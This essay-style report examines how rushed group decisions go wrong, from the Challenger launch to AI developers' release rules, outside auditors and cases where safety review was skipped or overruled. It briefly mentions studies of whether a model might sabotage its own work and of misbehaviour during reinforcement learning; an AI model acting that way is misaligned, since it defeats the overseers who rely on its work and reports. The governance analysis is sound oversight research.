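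Even skilled people make more mistakes when they hurry. In a small study, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) found that speed chess worsened masters' moves less than those of weaker players. However, Chabris and Hearst (2003) found that grandmasters made more serious mistakes in faster games, even though chess is a highly regular environment.

For familiar faults, such as a server running out of memory, on-call staff at an AI developer probably meet Klein's conditions. They see many of these faults and soon learn whether a fix worked. It is much less clear that anyone meets the conditions when an AI agent does something new, or for a release whose harms might appear months later, if at all. In those cases an experienced person's quick verdict deserves less weight than it would in a routine outage.

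The hidden-profile problem also affects experts. Larson and colleagues (1996) showed the members of three-person teams of doctors and medical students different videos of the same patients. The teams brought up shared information earlier and more often than information that only one member had. But the most senior doctors kept returning to the unshared facts as the discussion went on, so a good chair can partly correct the bias.

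Real teams also have advantages over groups of strangers in a laboratory. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that groups containing people who knew each other were better at solving a murder mystery when members held different clues, while strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. Colleagues at a company have usually worked together before, and can ask a follow-up question the next day. But unlike students in an experiment, they also have careers to protect and a boss in the room.

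Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues (2015), in *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion*, studied 111 project teams in real organisations and found that the effect of time pressure also depended partly on how well leaders organised the team's time. Laboratory percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a developer will get a release wrong. The more modest claim, that groups talk too much about what every member already knows, has held up in enough different settings to take seriously.

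### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. A presidential commission led by William Rogers took evidence from nearly everyone involved in the hurried decision to launch, so the public record of that decision is unusually complete.

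On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the night would be exceptionally cold. They worried that the rubber seals in the booster joints would seal too slowly in the cold. They had a few hours to prepare charts for a teleconference that evening with managers at NASA's Marshall and Kennedy centres. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight. The forecast for the launch was far lower.

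NASA's managers attacked the reasoning. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The company then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay and gave up when they saw nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without the engineers and told NASA the launch could go ahead.

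Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, refused to sign the new recommendation and kept arguing for a delay. His objections did not reach Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, or Jesse Moore, the NASA official with the final say on the launch. Neither man heard about the teleconference. Marshall's director did hear about it, but he was outside the formal chain for launch decisions and did not pass it on. The commission concluded that the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

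Anyone at the teleconference could have asked for some of the missing evidence. The engineers' charts of O-ring damage against temperature left out the flights without damage, and the remaining flights showed no obvious pattern. When the commission put the undamaged flights back in, it found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. People who have an afternoon to prepare their case tend to collect examples of the problem, and may not have time to think about what examples without the problem would show.

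The two sides also disagreed about who had to prove what. Lund told the commission that he was used to having to show that a launch was safe, but that night he felt Thiokol had to prove it was unsafe. When data is incomplete and only a few hours remain, the side that has to provide the proof will probably lose the argument.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan put much less weight on the deadline. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced how engineers and managers dealt with the joint over several years. When O-rings first came back damaged, staff studied the damage, decided it was within a safe margin and continued flying. The next, slightly worse result looked acceptable by comparison. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the managers followed NASA's procedures and applied a standard that had shifted gradually, with the engineers' agreement, rather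 than knowingly risking lives to keep to a schedule.

The days before the Challenger launch partly support Vaughan's explanation. NASA had already postponed the flight several times, most recently on 27 January because of a stuck hatch fitting and strong crosswinds. Managers determined to launch regardless of risk would not have stopped for the wind. But the delays also fit a milder version of the deadline explanation. Managers accepted delays for problems with a clear rule and a clear measurement, and a worried engineer with an incomplete chart had neither. An extra day might have let Thiokol produce the missing comparison, although people used to damaged O-rings might still have found a reason to fly. If Vaughan is right, removing a deadline won't help much when the group has already come to accept more risk.

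### Making disagreement useful

A common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's favoured option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. Its discussion of similar experiments suggests that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. This is a serious limitation, because groups need the most help when almost all the shared evidence points to the wrong option.

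In an experiment by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), a person who really disagreed led the other group members to think of more and better solutions than an appointed devil's advocate did, in any of three versions of the role. A likely reason is that people don't have to take a role-player seriously. Everyone knows that the critic will stop when the exercise ends, and the group may feel that it has dealt with the objections by hearing them. The researchers measured how people thought about the problem, though, and more ideas do not always lead to a better choice.

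Genuine disagreement seems to help with hidden profiles too, even when nobody starts out with the right answer. Stasser and Titus had hoped to see this when they split some groups between two inferior candidates, but only 12% of those groups chose the best one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) later ran a larger experiment and found that groups with divided opinions shared more information and made better decisions. A company can't produce real dissent on demand, but it can ask someone known to have doubts to attend the meeting. Boisjoly and Thompson attended the meeting at Thiokol and genuinely dissented, but their dissent achieved nothing because the managers could decide without them.

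Changing the order of a discussion takes almost no extra time. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that groups paid less attention to the relevant information if members began by saying which option they preferred. Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society that 90% of group discussions start this way. A chair with twenty minutes could ask for facts before opinions. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that structured discussion increased information sharing, and that teams that shared more performed better. It also found that teams shared less when their members were more different from one another. Safety researchers and product managers, who have the most to tell each other, may therefore need a structured discussion more than a group of similar specialists does.

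Klein suggests a premortem. Before a group commits to a plan, the leader asks everyone to imagine that it has already failed badly and to write down why. Because people write separately, a fact that only one of them knows is more likely to come out. Naming a weakness also becomes part of the task instead of an act of disloyalty. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked students to judge a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. That would be an improvement if the students had been overconfident, but the experiment did not test whether they then made better decisions.

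## Who is consulted and who decides under the written rules

At Thiokol, engineers could argue against a launch, but four managers had the power to approve it. AI developers' safety frameworks also separate advising from deciding. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff advises and the chief executive decides. Anthropic has given an outside trust some control over who checks its risk reports. Both companies still have a good deal of freedom to choose whom they consult.

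### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a release decision can involve two written reports. The Capabilities Report covers the automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group uses it to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or needs slower expert tests first. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each with a safeguard, and estimates how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.

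The advisory group can then recommend the release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This instruction is sensible for most reviews, but it discourages the group from recommending a long delay when nobody can yet say exactly what is wrong.

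The group's members are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive or a delegate appoints them for one-year terms and may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the chair can settle what the group recommends if members disagree. OpenAI promises to record the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework has no rule about recording a member's dissent.

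The group does have its own power to approve the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and to decide in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model. The second power may matter more than the group's advice on releases, since a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the chief executive's decisions, but the framework does not require its approval before a release. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, attorneys general secured commitments from the company on this kind of safety decision. The campaign argues that the nonprofit kept full control over such decisions and must answer for how staff handled the Hugging Face incident.

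European law adds another board. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI Ireland is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice, and its directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. For details of release decisions, the document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive decides. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not explain what happens if the Irish directors object to a release the chief executive has approved.

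Neither document sets a minimum time between the delivery of a report and the decision. The *Preparedness Framework* has a fast track for rare cases in which a severe risk develops quickly. Staff can ask the advisory group to process a report urgently, and the chair coordinates an immediate response with the chief executive. The fast track is not meant for meeting launch dates, but an ordinary review could be just as quick without breaking any rule.

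In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) planned safety drills as well as a fast track. The 2025 version gave the drills lower priority, in favour of continuous red-teaming, which tests the model and its safeguards. A drill would also test whether the right people respond when called.

The 2023 version also set a simpler limit on releases. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Both rules depend on judgement, but people outside the decision could more easily have noticed a breach of the older one.

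### The unfinished rewrite

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model with critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it rated Astra critical under the existing framework and described the required safeguards in the same announcement. OpenAI therefore had a critical model before it had published the update, and no replacement seems to have appeared by December.

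OpenAI has since changed some of its procedures. In November, it wrote that its determinations in the safety reviews between research, internal use and external release "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 framework, the group's review is a standard part of every covered deployment. Outsiders cannot tell whether the looser wording means that the group sees less than before or only that the new reviews include many small decisions that never needed its attention.

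### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Under that version, the chief executive and the officer together decided whether each model needed stronger safeguards and whether to release it. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need approval from either. The officer's position made it clear who had to answer for the policy, although both decision-makers worked for the company.

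The Trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's board. Its members are outsiders with no financial stake in the company, so they have less to lose from a delayed launch than executives or investors do.

Since version 3.0 of February 2026, Anthropic has organised its policy around Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Williams and Freund explain that each report also gives the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. If the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk compared with rivals' models, the board and the Trust must both approve it. Review is therefore binding when Anthropic uses the argument that competitive pressure makes most tempting.

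Anthropic gave the Trust further powers in version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026. The Trust may request an outside review of a Risk Report and approves the company's choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic therefore lets people with no stake in the launch request an outside review and reject reviewers they consider too close to the company.

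The outside review could still come too late to affect a release, because a report on all deployed models is not timed to the decision about one new model. The Trust can also hardly request a review of a problem it has not heard about. The regular briefings should help, although Anthropic's own staff give them. In version 3.3, of 26 May, the company also refined its rules for updating a single model's risk assessment between regular reports.

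Who decides matters more when the tests no longer give a clear answer. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for advanced AI research abilities, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, so as not to rely on those assessments alone. Careful people can disagree about a subjective assessment, so consulting only people who want to launch predictably biases the decision toward launching.

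Anthropic and OpenAI both let employees raise concerns about breaches of their policies. In early 2026 Anthropic added a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations. This may help a junior tester who suspects that a step is missing but doesn't want to accuse a manager. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reported breaches, but its framework doesn't require a release to wait until the investigation ends.

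### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The three other developers' 2025 frameworks described the decision in less detail. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 gave internal councils more formal power than OpenAI gives its advisory group. When a model reached an early-warning threshold, a corporate body such as the company's AGI Safety Council had to approve the response plan. Before the general release of a model with a dangerous capability, a corporate body also had to approve the safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are good enough. This amounted to a binding review, but the company could choose which body inside Google conducted it.

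Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published the same month, gave the decision to a leadership team. After reading the risk analysis, the team could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI said it intended to designate "risk owners", each responsible for reducing particular risks. Employees would then know whom to ask about a risk, but a risk owner would have only an advisory role without the power to stop a launch.

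The developers borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. This borrowing can spread weak wording as well as good procedures. The companies also still do much of the testing themselves, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, which describes automated tests and specialist red teams at Google DeepMind.

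The table compares the two developers with the most detailed rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the assessment | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Staff, in Risk Reports on all deployed models |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group; outside experts if OpenAI asks them | Outside reviewers, whom the Trust can request and must approve |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy before February 2026 |
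| Role of the board | Oversees through a committee; may reverse a decision | Must approve, with the Trust, if the decision relies on marginal risk |
| Timing | No minimum review time; fast track for urgent risks | Regular reports, with updates on single models in between |

### How a decision can escape review

Many of OpenAI's rules on consultation contain an exception. If the company judges that a release warrants deeper testing, it works with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". Its justification for accepting a risk draws on external experts "as available and appropriate". Some flexibility is reasonable, because few people can evaluate a model's ability to assist with threats such as biological weapons, and they may be busy. But if a launch is a week away, outside experts will almost always be unavailable. A company could keep the flexibility and make the exception harder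 to abuse by recording who decided not to consult anyone outside the company, and why.

The advisory group's independence is also limited because the person it advises chooses its members. A member who often recommends delay may worry about not being reappointed the next year. But there are good reasons for the arrangement, since insiders know the systems and a chief executive is more likely to listen to people they chose. Longer terms, or letting the board appoint one or two members, would reduce the pressure without losing the expertise.

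OpenAI has sometimes asked outsiders anyway. Before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, the company tested whether someone with bad intentions could train it further to make it dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the advisory group. METR describes its review as intentionally narrow, and a nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval for what it published. In December 2025, OpenAI also announced plans for a Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced cyber defenders would advise its teams.

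Adding readers helps less when they all depend on the same report. Suppose the advisory group, the chief executive and the board's committee each have a 70% chance of noticing a serious problem that the report describes. If they judge independently, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that the report omits the problem, the chance that everyone misses it rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22%, and a fourth reader would lower it only to about 21%. These numbers are invented, but they show why letting the advisory group question a tester directly can be more useful than sending the report to another committee.

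Some decisions may not reach the advisory group. The *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers internal systems only if they substantially advance what AI agents can do. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's new safety reviews narrow this gap. But the July breach began in testing, so a rule that takes effect when employees start using a model for work may come too late for the most capable models.

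The two OpenAI frameworks also define severe harm differently. The governance framework includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident expected to kill 200 people would count under the governance framework but might not trigger the *Preparedness Framework*'s fuller procedure.

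Small updates are harder to deal with. OpenAI's framework covers them if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but somebody has to test an update to find such an increase. Models that OpenAI fine-tunes or shrinks from an already cleared model ordinarily need no further safety measures. Under the governance framework, an updated model may get only a "light touch" evaluation. The company also need not update its report to European regulators if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

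Reviewing every minor update in full would be wasteful and could leave less time for the important ones. But if each of ten minor updates raises a model's score on some dangerous task by 4%, the last version scores 48% higher than the original. OpenAI's thresholds offer some protection because they stay fixed from one update to the next, unlike NASA's standard for O-rings. But they only work if someone periodically measures the model against them.

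A minimum testing period would address both internal use and the lack of time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a law requiring a testing period of 10 days at first, which might later rise to 90. A developer would give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model. Until the period ended, staff could use that version only for safety testing, although they could continue to train it. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to respond to a specific incident.

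The rule would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one that completed the waiting period, so a series of small updates would eventually trigger it. It would not ensure that a company used the time for testing, since the company could leave the model untouched for nine days and test it on the tenth. Even so, managers would have less reason to cut the tests short if doing so no longer brought the launch forward.

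### What the law adds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that follow it must assign responsibility for managing and overseeing severe risks, which is the basis for the role of OpenAI's Irish board. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, including their internal governance practices, and to follow it. Neither requires a regulator to approve a release, so a company that consults the wrong people can still release its model, though it may have to explain its decision later.

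Requiring a company to follow its own framework makes the promises in it more credible. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague, because a company can't easily break a promise that it "may" consult someone. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the boards in America and Ireland receive important changes "for oversight". OpenAI must publish those changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it weakens a rule.

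California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered agencies to implement both faster than planned.

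On 18 November a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended going further. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that was not independent enough. The panel also asked California to consider letting officials assign auditors to developers, who now choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Assigned auditors would worry less about the next contract but might start out knowing less about the company's systems. These are only recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December.

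### The White House accord and the evaluators inside OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. OpenAI already had such a committee, so the auditor is the more important addition for that company.

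An auditor would normally check whether a company follows its own rules, for example whether the advisory group saw a report before a launch. The auditor can easily confirm that a meeting took place, but also has to judge the quality of the evidence presented there, which is harder. A commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on a policy framework that OpenAI had proposed warns that third-party audits of frontier developers depend on methods that do not yet exist.

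Earlier in September, Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for escalating serious findings.

OpenAI had already tried external review on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI's devices. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which the company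 could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

The agreements of 16 November are more generous in some respects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors, and includes procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee said.

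The assessors will still see much less than an employee would. Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Boise State Public Radio reports, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a manager has ignored a warning is unlikely to approach Apollo on those terms. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, recalls outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more. He is in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his complaint.

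OpenAI has some reason to be cautious. CNA notes that AI companies fear evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, and this kind of work has no agreed standards. But approving contacts in advance does little to protect trade secrets if the approved employees know the same secrets as everyone else. Limiting what assessors may copy or publish would address the problem more directly.

The four assignments are also likely to differ in independence. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which thezvi compares to contract work. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that only employees use. As thezvi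 points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. The assessments provide outside scrutiny of OpenAI's safeguards but do not yet audit its decisions. By December 2026 OpenAI had completed the summer pilot and signed the four agreements, but the broader monitoring review with METR still depended on agreement about its scope. OpenAI and Transluce also plan an eight-week assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions.

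## Decisions where consultation was skipped or overruled

Consultation rules help only when people follow them and take the answers seriously. Six decisions at OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show three ways consultation can fail. In some, nobody asked the people who should have had a say. In others, somebody bypassed a required review or tried to. In one, decision-makers heard an objection and went ahead anyway.

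| Decision | Date | Who decided | What failed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | OpenAI's management | Nobody told the outside directors | Former directors, some under oath |
| Dismissal of Sam Altman | 16–17 November 2023 | Four directors | No notice and no full inquiry | A law firm's review, in summary |
| Test of GPT-4 in India | Late 2022 | Microsoft | The test began before the safety board's approval | Sworn testimony and Microsoft's confirmation |
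| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | Murati, who had it reviewed | Altman allegedly said it needed no review | Murati's sworn testimony |
| Change to Grok's instructions | 14 May 2025 | An unnamed xAI employee | The employee got around code review | xAI's statement |
| Update to GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI, which names nobody | Test results outweighed testers' unease | OpenAI's own account |

Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from a lawsuit tried in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. Witnesses testified under oath, but several had fallen out with Altman, and Musk's lawyers used their testimony to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).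 The case was about OpenAI's change of corporate structure, so the verdict does not settle who told whom what.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when ChatGPT launched, told a podcast in May 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," as quoted by Fortune (2024). Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports similar testimony from Shivon Zilis, a third director, who said the board had been extremely concerned. Zilis has children with Musk, so she is not a neutral witness. Altman and two other executives also sat on the board, so Toner presumably meant the directors who did not work at the company.

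In OpenAI's reply, Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues and pointed to a review of Altman's dismissal. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* noted that he did not address her specific claims. Three accounts are compatible, and two of them were given under oath, so it is fairly safe to believe that the outside directors did not know.

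OpenAI's management may not have thought there was much to tell the board about ChatGPT. The company launched it quietly, describing it as a model that "interacts in a conversational way", according to the South China Morning Post. Developers could already use similar models. Boards don't usually approve individual products, and the directors would probably have had no reason to object to this one. They complained about missing information, and none of them is on record as citing a rule that management broke.

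Within weeks of its release, ChatGPT was a huge success and had started the commercial race that now drives release dates across the industry. Managers have to judge, often alone, whether a decision is important enough for the board before they know its consequences. Telling directors about every public launch takes one email and is safer than relying on managers to spot the important ones.

Toner also said that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, she said this made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes worked. If she is right, the directors had formal power over Altman but could do little to correct particular decisions, because they heard about them too late or not at all. They could still dismiss him, but that would be a drastic response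 to poor communication.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a document dismissing Altman. The document named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Altman and the public the next day. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, found out moments before the announcement.

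The directors had weeks to think about the decision, but almost everyone else learned of it too late to comment. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. By October the board was seriously discussing Altman's dismissal. Sutskever had also given his fellow directors a 52-page memo, using screenshots and other material from Murati.

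Toner said on the podcast that the directors told hardly anyone except their lawyers that they were considering dismissing Altman, because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine the board if he suspected anything. This fear was reasonable, since a chief executive who learns that directors may dismiss him can rally investors and staff before they vote.

Altman rallied employees after OpenAI's board dismissed him. More than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and Murati was the first to sign. The directors replaced her as interim chief executive with an outsider, Emmett Shear, within two days of dismissing Altman. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. The dismissal also coincided with a planned sale of employees' shares, as TechCrunch points out, so many of the people who wanted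 Altman back stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

The directors could have foreseen some of this and asked about it without telling the whole company. They had talked to Murati about Altman's conduct but evidently did not make sure that she would defend their decision to her staff. Toner testified that Murati refused to stay on as interim chief unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, while the board was counting on Murati to legitimize it. Toner said Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind", apparently meaning that Murati's own stance would sway others. Murati criticised the decision and testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

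In December 2023 Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened (OpenAI, 2023). The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review found that the directors had dismissed Altman on "an abridged timeframe", without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It also found that they had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not oblige them to. Taylor added that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODAloop (2024).

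OpenAI never published a full report of the investigation. In *OpenAI #16*, the commentator thezvi calls it "mostly fake", arguing that it looked for crimes and ignored the wider question of Altman's honesty. This criticism makes the company's renewed confidence in Altman less convincing, but it casts much less doubt on the findings about haste, which agree with Toner's own description of how few people the directors told.

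The review also found that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, but TechCrunch lists an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India among the board's reasons. Both may be right, because the directors may have cared less about the danger of the test than about Altman not telling them.

The outside directors had complained that management excluded them, but they then failed to consult nearly everyone their own decision would affect. They were independent of management, yet they still had the weaknesses of a small group whose members already agree. Before voting, they could have commissioned a short confidential inquiry or heard Altman's answer. That would have given up the advantage of surprise, which lasted only a few days anyway.

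### Two ways around a safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve powerful new models before either company released them. (TechCrunch describes it as OpenAI's own.) In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had approved it. When the New York Times reported this in June 2024, Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed that small tests had used the model without prior review. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, later described the incident in court. Nobody has said publicly who at Microsoft allowed the tests.

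OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. According to a magazine investigation quoted by thezvi, an employee stopped McCauley after a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. The investigation also reported that at the same meeting, in December 2022, Altman assured directors that a safety panel had approved various GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones.

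Campbell conceded that the model in India did not pose a huge risk. She objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Thezvi believes the test had a lasting effect because it put accounts of "Sydney", the Bing chatbot's strange persona, into later models' training data, but that would be difficult to verify. Campbell's argument is better because it holds even if the test did no harm. Employees who get used to skipping reviews of harmless models will have little practice in waiting for one when a model is dangerous.

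An engineer might also, understandably, have thought of a small trial as research rather than a release. If a board takes weeks to approve a trial with a few users, people will be tempted to classify more trials as research. A faster review for small trials would remove much of that temptation. But OpenAI would still have had to trust Microsoft to wait, because Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine.

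The other case comes from Murati's recorded deposition, shown to the court on 6 May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not have to go through the safety board. She asked Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. According to Peters, she then sent the model through the board as a precaution. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, she said no.

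Peters does not name the model. Based on the same magazine investigation, *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, said that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was giving an opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume. If the model in Murati's testimony was GPT-4 Turbo, her account contradicts the most serious of those assumed facts, because she says she had the model reviewed.

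Murati's account deserves weight because she took part in both conversations and, as Harrison Dupré (2026) emphasises in *Under Threat of Perjury*, could have been prosecuted for lying. But a discrepancy between what Altman and Kwon said does not by itself show that Altman lied, since he may have misunderstood what a lawyer told him. An OpenAI representative told the magazine that the matter was "not a big deal".

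Whatever Altman's motive, one spoken sentence from him nearly led the company to skip a safety review, which went ahead because Murati checked what he had said. Many subordinates would not have checked up on their chief executive, especially shortly before a launch. A company can spare them that awkwardness by accepting exemptions only in writing from the person authorized to grant them. Murati would then have had to ask Kwon for the document as a matter of routine.

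### The changes to Grok's instructions

A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour within minutes by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. Because this requires no retraining, there is no built-in delay in which someone could object.

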